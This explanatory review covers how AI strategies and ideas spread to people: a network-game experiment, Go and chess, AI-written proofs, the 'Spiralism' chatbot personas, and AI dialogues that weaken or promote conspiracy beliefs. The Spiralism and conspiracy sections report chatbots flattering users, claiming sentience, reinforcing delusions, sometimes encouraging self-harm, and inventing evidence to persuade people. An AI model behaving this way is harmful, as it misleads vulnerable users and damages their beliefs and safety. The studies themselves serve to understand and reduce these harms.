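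Players also wrote descriptions of their approach, which the next generation never saw. In the mixed populations, the share of learners who mentioned deliberately accepting losses rose from 2.7% before they watched a demonstrator to 39.8% afterwards. The later figure ranged from about 30% to 50% across generations. One player's advice began, "Take a loss for the first three moves". Another, who had not learned the strategy, wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

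Some people could state the idea without being able to use it. Seven people in the first generation of the human-only populations wrote something similar, such as "you have to reduce some points to gain some", but their scores were no better. Most of them had probably guessed that losses could raise their final score but had not worked out how many to take.

### Hard to find, possible to learn, visibly better

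Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's strategy can have a lasting effect on how people solve problems if people are unlikely to discover it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can recognise that it works better. These three conditions correspond to variation, transmission and selection in the study of cultural evolution.

The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to design a task that met all three requirements. In the first round, people could not repeat the strategy even after seeing it. In the second, only 4 of 10 could use the strategy with written instructions. A simpler version was easy to learn, but some people found the strategy without help. The researchers eventually hid the unexplored parts of the network so that nobody could spot the large rewards and work backwards from them.

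The experiment therefore shows that people can keep using a machine's strategy after the machine is gone, but it doesn't show how many real problems resemble the one it tested. Every mixed population also met all three conditions. For example, no group had to choose demonstrators without seeing their scores, so the experiment alone can't show how much the scores mattered.

The researchers varied the conditions in a computer simulation, where the chance of discovering a strategy after k attempts at it is 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ, and d is the chance of success on each attempt. Suppose d is 0.001. A simulated person who makes ten attempts and spends only 1% of them on the unfamiliar strategy has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering it. Across 20 generations of 20 such people, the chance that anyone discovers it is only 4%. A machine that makes 1,000 attempts and spends half of them on the unfamiliar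 strategy has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. With 100,000 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed.

Even after it was discovered, the strategy tended to die out if it was hard to learn, if learners paid little attention to differences in score, or if luck made the scores unreliable. Choosing a good demonstrator mattered less when machines were present in every generation, because learners could keep learning the strategy from them. These results illustrate the theory more than they test it, since the researchers built the theory's assumptions into the simulation.

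### Go and chess

Professional Go players have had years to learn from machines. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs had followed by 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare each player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the move KataGo rated best. The quality of play by this measure changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of the other programs.

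To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in their data contained. They subtracted that move's number from 60, because they examined only the first 60 moves. A game that first departed from the record at move 10 would score 50, and one that departed earlier would score higher. Scores jumped after the new programs appeared, even though they should fall over time as the record of past games grows.

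New moves also came much closer in quality to other moves. Before the programs appeared, a game's first new move scored 0.61 lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was only 0.09. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to explore and that this improved their decisions. But new moves were still slightly worse than other moves on average, and the other moves had also improved, by 0.60, so novelty can explain only part of the improvement.

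The researchers tested whether players had improved only by memorising the programs' moves. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's first choice also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by then almost every game had reached a position that nobody could have memorised. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's line.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, although a player whose move differs from KataGo's first choice could have memorised it from another program. The data also don't record how each player trained, and the study had no control group of professionals without access to the programs. The long flat trend before 2016 makes a coincidence hard to believe, but the study cannot separate the effect of seeing AlphaGo's games from the effect of practising with software.

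In chess, researchers have tried to teach people a machine's ideas directly. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract concepts from the program and find positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions after studying examples. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, this work suggests that testing whether one AI can teach a concept to another could help identify concepts people can learn.

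The chess study shows that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's knowledge. Its researchers say more cautiously that the program "may" contain knowledge that people do not have. The study tested four players on specially chosen positions, so it gives little indication of whether the concepts would change how grandmasters play in tournaments.

### Making AI-written mathematics usable

Mathematicians in 2026 can check an AI's proof without understanding the idea behind it, so they may not learn to use that idea elsewhere.

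The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and turn them into the same number of new ones using only addition and multiplication. For each point, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether the map can be reversed nearby. The conjecture held, in effect, that a polynomial map that can be reversed near every point can also be reversed as a whole. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables:

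F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Alpöge said an AI system, Claude Fable, had done work that led to the counterexample, and that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question. They verified the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle, and others published verifications the same day.

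A patient student could check it by hand. The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map can be reversed near every point. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell which of them produced it.

The calculation does not show why the formula works. A day after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He notes that the determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. Other mathematicians had already explained the example geometrically, but Tao wanted an explanation that used little algebraic geometry and left as few "miracles" as possible.

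He split the problem into parts, beginning with ordinary multiplication. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic, and the same cubic can come from several pairs. For example, t(t − 1)(t − 2) is t times (t − 1)(t − 2), (t − 1) times t(t − 2), and (t − 2) times t(t − 1). The product does not determine the pair, so the whole map cannot be reversed.

Near any one pair, however, the map can be reversed if L and Q share no root. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to L. But doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so the cubic alone doesn't determine the pair. Tao removes this freedom by setting the resultant of L and Q to 1. This also guarantees that they share no root, because the resultant is zero whenever they do.

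The remaining problem is that the allowed pairs form a curved four-dimensional space, while the counterexample needs ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao takes a three-dimensional slice and shows by calculation that one kind of slice is ordinary space in different coordinates. He writes that he lacks "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this step. Working through the coordinates gives the original formula, apart from simple changes of variable.

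Tao's account showed readers where the three matching inputs come from and which step remains surprising, so they can look for the same pattern elsewhere. It did not make the result any more certain than the proof checkers already had. He also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, so AI contributed to the explanation as well as the discovery. *Jacobian Conjecture*, a separate attempt by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, gives a less complete explanation, covering which combinations of variables appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them.

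Many results are much harder to understand. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. He describes many of their proofs as cryptic, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary complications, even when they contain important new ideas. "Writing down an impenetrable solution is barely progress at all," he writes. People write such proofs too, and he gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, which other mathematicians have been unable to understand.

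In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems. The proof came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, so people could trust it even though they could not yet learn from it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, compared the text to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why.

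Some researchers who use AI check and simplify its ideas before they publish. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song released a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the three wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

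The best earlier method without random choices was nearly as fast, so the improvement hardly matters in practice. The paper's value is therefore mostly in its ideas, which other researchers can use only if they understand them. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another algorithms paper, cited it the same month, so other researchers noticed the result quickly, but the citation doesn't show that they had learned its method.

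Tao praises similar work in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026). Four mathematicians had used AI to disprove a conjecture about shifted copies of a function. They wrote the final arguments by hand, gave a readable overview, related the result to earlier research and checked it numerically. By contrast, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI describes how staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the AI's proofs, and says it hopes mathematicians will put the results in context.

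That leaves people with a lot of work for which they may get little credit. Cohn notes that mathematicians value polishing a discovery less than making one, though he expects this to change. It is also unclear how much readers have learned from the digested proofs, because nobody has tested those readers the way Brinkmann and colleagues tested their players.

### Ideas without a score or a proof

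In all these cases, people could judge a machine's idea without relying on how convincing it sounded. The players saw scores, Go professionals won or lost games, and mathematicians could check proofs. A framing seldom comes with such a test. One chatbot might describe a tax as a burden and another as a contribution to public services. Both descriptions can be accurate, and no score shows which is the better way to think about the tax.

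When people choose between framings, they may pick the one that is clearest, most familiar or most popular with their friends. The British writers in the earlier experiment often preferred AI paragraphs that made them sound clearer and more confident, even though those paragraphs also exaggerated their views. A framing may spread because people like it or encounter it often, so its spread is poor evidence that it helps them reason.

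The contrast is only partial. A framing can lead to predictions or decisions that turn out badly, although the results may take years to appear and may have many other causes. A score can also measure the wrong thing. For example, debaters coached on an AI's replies can count how many listeners they persuade, but a falsehood may persuade as many as the truth. Brinkmann and colleagues add that people may have good ethical reasons not to explore some strategies that machines find.

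A chatbot's framing may also survive with less selection. In the network game, no machines played after the first generation, so the strategy lasted only where people kept choosing and learning it. Chatbots stay available, so new users can pick up the framing directly from them even if earlier users have dropped it.

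## Mystical language that spread from chatbots to online groups

In April 2025, apparently unconnected chatbot users began posting similar texts about spirals, recursion, resonance and AI that had "awakened". Most of them had been talking to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The software engineer Adele Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. The evidence consists of public posts, interviews and some chat logs, as nobody ran an experiment on these users.

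The wording is easy to recognise. David, a Reddit user interviewed for Rolling Stone's *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots*, has the line "I've seen the mirror, remembered my name" in his profile. In an exchange printed in another Rolling Stone report, a man asked ChatGPT why it had come to him as an AI, and it replied in part, "Ready to remember. Ready to awaken." *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's March 2026 update for CivAI, quotes a post with the line "A Spiral remembers as it rotates." In many posts, "the Flame" means an AI's self-awareness, and "the Ache" means its pain at losing its memory between chats.

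### From one chat to another

Some of these conversations began with ordinary tasks. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes a teacher whose partner first used ChatGPT to organise his daily schedule. Within four or five weeks he was listening to it over her, and its messages called him a "spiral starchild". *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) profiles a screenwriter who had used the chatbot to outline screenplays before the conversations changed in spring 2025.

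A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one mystical passage makes another more likely. Some topics seem to encourage this more than others. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), research by the AI company Anthropic found that emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved several models away from their usual assistant manner. Conversations about coding and writing had much less effect.

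At some point the chatbot's replies settle into a persona, a consistent character with a name and its own vocabulary. The user then introduces it on Reddit, usually with a short preamble and then a long manifesto in the persona's voice. Lopez noticed that users posted less about their earlier interests, and that many began co-signing posts with the AI. Users also pasted their chatbots' replies to one another so that two personas could converse, and one user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots."

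Pasting a chatbot's text is weak evidence that a person has adopted its language, as it was when scientists pasted text containing "delve". David's email to Rolling Stone shows belief more clearly. In it, he describes the "emergence of sovereign beings" and explains his own term for their consciousness, though he could have drafted the email with a chatbot too.

Users also shared prompts, which Lopez calls "seeds", that could produce a similar persona in someone else's chat. A seed describes or evokes the persona, and a model given a page about spirals and awakening tends to continue in the same style. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. This small, informal test shows that pasting in the text is sometimes enough to bring the persona back.

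A "spore" is a longer record of one persona, which lets a user restore it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards. The chatbot wrote one describing "her" as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted this into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then presented the result as "emergent behavior", although the user had supplied the description.

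Lopez assembled the sequence from many accounts, and its steps varied in order and timing. The role of seeds at the start is also unclear. In the few transcripts that Lopez found in 2025, users had often begun with a seed, but according to the 2026 update, the behaviour usually appeared without one.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic observed a similar drift when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a human user, as described in the model's 2025 system card, the company's report on its tests of the model. According to CivAI, these conversations had a strong tendency to move towards consciousness, spirituality and mysticism, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. One message included the lines "All gratitude in one spiral, All recognition in one turn". Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers had neither trained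 the model to do this nor predicted it.

This is good evidence that at least one model tends to produce such language in open-ended conversation, since there was no spiritual seeker whose views it could echo. But each copy was replying to another agreeable assistant, and a slight tendency in each reply can grow into a strong one over a long exchange. A human partner who changes the subject would interrupt that. Lopez believes that the Claude conversations and the Reddit posts are examples of the same phenomenon, but their similar wording doesn't show that they have the same cause.

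*Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents there seem to have created a religion called Crustafarianism. This later example is harder to interpret because people set up such agents and can tell them what to post, and because the web already contained a lot of text about awakened AI by then.

### Where the language came from

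The models could produce this language without the 2025 posts. TechRepublic reports that Lopez induced similar behaviour in Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 4B, whose training data ended in August 2024. The elements of this language must therefore have been in earlier text, or the model must have combined them itself.

Stories of awakened machines and spirits in chatbots predate the spring of 2025. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's LaMDA model was conscious and said he had been teaching it to meditate, according to RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025). Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (February 2025) describes people who believed they had found "quasi-autonomous mythological entities" inside language models. They already had followers and a crypto token.

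New Age practice also gives some users a ready way to interpret what chatbots write. *An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026) discusses reporting by Sam Kestenbaum on people who use ChatGPT to summon spirits. They believe the spirits were always there and see the chatbot as a faster Ouija board, not as a living being. One man says he had been hearing from a spirit called Verya for years before ChatGPT existed, though nobody can check this.

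So older writing could have supplied the imagery, while the models selected and combined it. "The Ache" may be an example. Lopez knows of no science fiction about a being that suffers because its conversations are reset, and suggests that the model is predicting how a human in that position might feel. A model trained on a lot of writing about grief and memory loss could make that prediction without experiencing anything.

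But old texts don't explain the timing. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, yet Lopez found almost nothing that matched the pattern before January 2025, and then a sudden increase at the start of April. Lopez mainly suspects OpenAI's March 27 update to the model. On April 10 OpenAI let ChatGPT remember past chats, which users think also played a role. A late-April update, notorious for making the model flatter users, came too late to have started the increase. In *Spiralware*, Pollak considers the memory feature and GPT-4o's agreeableness the likely causes. Because several changes came within five weeks, the dates alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

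### Chatbots that agree too readily

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, could turn a passing interest in mysticism into a conviction, whether the user or the model first mentioned spirals. Lopez found a few personas that opposed Spiralism, as this loose set of beliefs came to be known, and they seemed to be mirroring users who also opposed it.

The most detailed evidence comes from Moore and colleagues, who analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to the users or their families. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, although the researchers could not identify the model nine participants had used. They defined 28 features, such as a claim to be sentient, and used a language model to label every message. Its labels matched the majority of human judges 77.9% of the time in a sample of 560.

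Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Every participant discussed awakening, consciousness or similar themes with the chatbot at least four times. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued more than 50% longer after such a claim.

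These are correlations, so a claim of sentience may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to ask about sentience. The paper gives the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Either figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group of ordinary chats, especially because the researchers counted summaries of what the user had said as sycophantic.

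*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a chatbot's agreement could produce false beliefs even in a person who reasons well. A Bayesian reasoner revises a belief by multiplying its odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the AI has awakened, and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if this is true as if it is false. Four agreeing replies multiply the odds by 2⁴ = 16, giving 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies are not evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 20%.

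In the paper's simulations, some simulated users still spiralled into false beliefs when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, or when it could make only true statements. A chatbot limited to true statements can presumably still mislead by picking facts that suit the user. The simulations show that sycophancy could cause delusions even when users reason carefully, but they involve no real people, so they cannot show how often this happens.

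One user's account shows how hard it is to learn anything from a sycophantic chatbot. After six months of believing that ChatGPT might be conscious, the user showed its claims to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which challenged them. ChatGPT then withdrew them and replied, "We were trying to please you." Lopez points out in the CivAI article that this confession was probably sycophantic too.

Sycophancy is a better explanation for why a persona lasts than for why so many personas talked about spirals. Users who bring different ideas to an agreeable chatbot should end up with different mythologies, unless the model also contributes some of the content. Some users were upset to see other people post what they had thought were their own private insights, which suggests that they got these ideas from the same model rather than from one another.

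### How selection may exaggerate the pattern

Lopez searched for accounts that fitted a pattern and treated certain alchemical symbols as a good sign of a Spiral persona. Such a search will find texts that resemble one another, but will miss people who never posted and people whose chatbots described awakening in the language of Norse myth or quantum physics. Journalists are also more likely to report the strangest cases.

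Selection could therefore make the texts look more uniform and more common than they were. It cannot explain the Gemma test or the conversations between copies of Claude. It also does not fully explain the sudden increase in April, although news and forum discussion may have encouraged more people to post.

The posts may also have had few readers. Drawing on reporting by The Verge, Brinsa (2026) writes in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. If so, most people probably got the language from a chatbot rather than from other users. The groups would then be a meeting place for people who had already had similar conversations.

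### Numbers and harm

Lopez estimated that the number of cases on Reddit and four other online platforms reached roughly 10,000 during 2025, TechRepublic reports. The estimate leaves out private conversations. Lopez cites a figure of about 190 million daily ChatGPT users at the time, which works out to about one visible case for every 19,000 daily users.

About 30% of the cases Lopez tracked led to a project, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Most cases did not involve psychosis, but Lopez still considers most of the relationships harmful because the personas reinforced false beliefs, and compares the personas to parasites. Heavy cannabis use, psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to be the strongest predictors, but this impression comes from public posts, with no comparison group.

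A commenter on the original post objected that the parasite comparison ignores what the users believe. Someone who thinks a sentient being is trapped and needs help has an understandable reason to post on its behalf, so the behaviour may be misguided altruism. Lopez replied that a parasite's host can be willing, and that the chatbots had also encouraged users' sense of their own importance. If belief drives the posting, people should stop once they conclude the persona is not sentient, and some of those who recovered did stop.

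One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in the chat logs that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The researchers had recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so these figures do not measure the risk to a typical user or spiral group member.

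### After GPT-4o was withdrawn

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and restored it within days after users campaigned for its return. An OpenAI employee observed that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for it back. By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals.

The company retired the model again in February 2026, and posts associated with Spiralism fell sharply, according to TechRepublic, which cites The Verge. But Lopez described about half of the original accounts as still active and devoted to the subject. The remaining users may have been posting less often, or the two counts may have covered different accounts.

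The decline fits the idea that GPT-4o sustained the behaviour, but it may have had other causes. Some users had already left after catching their chatbot in an obvious lie, and others may have lost interest. Newer models can still produce similar personas under some conditions, and users have moved old personas to Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Claude.

Some users wrote their manifestos partly so that future models would train on them. A small amount of text can influence a model. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later presented the condition as real. But a future model that talks about spirals may not have learned to do so from these users, since Gemma 3 could do it without having seen their posts.

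## Conversations that weaken or strengthen belief in conspiracy theories

The chatbots that talked about spirals mostly agreed with their users. Several teams have instead instructed chatbots to disagree with people who believe conspiracy theories, which blame important events on secret plots by powerful people. Psychologists have often assumed that such beliefs meet emotional needs, such as a wish for certainty or control, and that evidence therefore does little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another possibility, that believers had never heard a good answer to their particular reasons for believing.

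### Eight minutes of argument

The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned most participants to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the model each participant's reasons and instructed it to change that person's mind. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

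In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. The difference was 12.3 points in the second experiment and 11.0 in a supplementary sample of less attentive participants. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated group rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group, so most believers became less sure of their theory but did not give it up.

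The paper also reports the two main effects as 1.15 and 0.79 SD, several times the effects of slanted autocomplete or search summaries. Part of the difference arises because only people who rated their theory in the upper half of the scale took part, so their starting answers had an SD of only about 15 points. In a group with an SD of 25, a fall of 16.8 points would be 0.67 SD.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings straight after the conversation. About 14% did not respond, but even if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Few other experiments on AI and opinion have followed participants for so long.

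The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories they did not address. Among 15 popular theories, belief in those a participant had accepted at the start fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group. The chatbot did not reliably reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, but participants named these in only 1.2% of cases, so the estimate is very imprecise. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

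Later trials applied the method to other theories. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking to an AI about those claims reduced their confidence in them more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, reports lasting reductions in a study it supported.

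Recent events are a harder test for chatbots, because there may be little settled evidence and the model may have seen none of it in training. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), participants discussed the attempted assassination of Donald Trump with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, read fixed information about it, or discussed something unrelated. In *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Uko (2026) reports that chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories as they emerge. Many of these trials share researchers and methods, so their results are not fully independent.

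### Facts compared with rapport

Evidence may explain why a chatbot changes someone's mind, but so may its patience, politeness, apparent neutrality or the amount it writes. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people, the first using GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
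|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Usual version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participant's evidence left out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
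| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Usual version | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without facts clearly did worse than the usual one. Most of the groups had about 130 people, so the researchers could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the usual effect. Being open about the AI's purpose, for instance, might reduce the effect by a point or two without the researchers detecting it.

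The role of rapport is clearest from two versions of the AI, one told only to inform and one told to avoid facts. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five families. The version told only to inform built much less rapport (1.42 SD less than usual) but used about as much evidence, and belief fell as far as before. The version told to avoid facts built as much rapport as usual but used far less evidence (1.90 SD less), and the drop in belief was about two-thirds smaller.

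In the version without facts, the AI still told people that their theory was false. It then used stories and analogies, or appealed to feelings. With someone who believed that the American government was behind the 9/11 attacks, it might acknowledge the emotion behind the belief and ask the person to think of the victims and rescuers. Conversations in this version averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

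This is good evidence that a conversation needs some kind of argument to have its full effect. It is weaker evidence about facts, because the instruction removed facts, sources and logical reasoning all at once. The AI used appeals to empathy instead, which some people may have found evasive or patronising. The experiments show that warmth is unnecessary, but Costello and colleagues did not test whether adding more of it would help.

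The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and they were less convinced of it afterwards. Approaches other than supplying counterevidence may therefore also work. *Dialogues on Democracy* tailored some conversations to the participant's values and others to the information behind their claim, and found no significant difference in the result. Both kinds of conversation included fact-checking, so the comparison does not show how well an appeal to values would work alone.

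More facts did not clearly help either. The short replies contained about half as many words as usual and a third fewer claims, but belief fell at least as far. A single message written for the person had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (range 58% to 101%). The effect seems to depend on whether the evidence answers the person's own reasons. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could do about as well as the AI if they had comparable evidence, although few could match its speed or its knowledge of so many theories.

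*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that belief still fell when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the effect does not seem to depend entirely on people deferring to AI because they think machines are objective. The full title of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a trial that labelled its chatbot as either human or AI, adds that they do so "despite being perceived as AI". In data pooled from three experiments, belief fell by a further 2.1 points for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, but it still fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust.

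### The same method in reverse

People can seldom check a claim during a conversation, so false evidence might persuade them as well as true evidence does. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The researchers recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, with ratings between 25 and 75, so that belief could move either way. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the researchers told the model it could invent evidence.

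The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically reliable.

The experiment had no control group because people who discussed unrelated topics in earlier trials had hardly changed their beliefs. But those people were believers, and unsure people may behave differently. If ratings would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as they did in the control group of *Just the Facts*, then the model lowered belief by 10.7 points in one group and raised it by 15.0 in the other. The difference between the two groups would still be 25.7 points, but the estimate of how much more the model raised belief than lowered it would change.

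Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for a theory moved 7% that far. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. The scale may explain part of the difference, because the average starting rating was 55, and someone who starts above 60 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by that much.

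Participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy theory more highly than the one that argued against it. They gave it 6.15 out of 10 for how much new information it provided, compared with 5.14 for the other model. They also rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased. One sentence in the paper, about ratings pooled from all four experiments, reports the opposite preference, but this contradicts the paper's abstract and discussion.

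These ratings have a fairly innocent explanation. Everyone had chosen a theory they found partly credible, so one model supported their judgement while the other challenged it. Many people had probably also heard the official account before, whereas invented details would have been new to them. Even so, the ratings show that user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is telling the truth.

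### From 49 to 99 to 10

The second experiment used the standard version of GPT-4o available at the time, and its safeguards made little difference. The model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and belief rose by 11.9 points.

One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. GPT-4o endorsed the idea with invented evidence. The participant first remarked that the spraying seemed to affect "more than behavior", later wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power", and rated the idea at 99 after the conversation.

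The researchers then told the participant that the AI might have used false information, and a second copy of GPT-4o went through the claims. It explained, for example, that the trails behind aircraft are condensation. The participant's final rating was 10. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, but the earlier rise of 50 points was about four times the average.

The correction worked for the group as well. In the first experiment, it lowered belief by 19.2 points from its peak, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below the start. But people who were misled and then corrected finished less sceptical than people who had heard only the case against a theory, whose belief ended about 12 points below its starting level.

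The conditions for correction were also close to ideal. Everyone in the misled group was corrected immediately, by a model that had the full transcript and the instructions given to the model that misled them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may not hear a correction for weeks, if at all. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not leave people misled to see how long the false belief would last, so they have no follow-up comparable to the two-month one from 2024.

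### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of its claims in favor of the theories as false, down from 22.8%. Its arguments for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 before, while its arguments against them lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

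The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as asked and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85.2%, the model did argue for the theory, but belief rose by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the earlier effect. The weighted average is 0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.3, close to the measured rise of 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the model changing sides. By this arithmetic, weaker persuasion in the remaining conversations contributed about as much, though the two sets of conversations may have concerned different kinds of theory.

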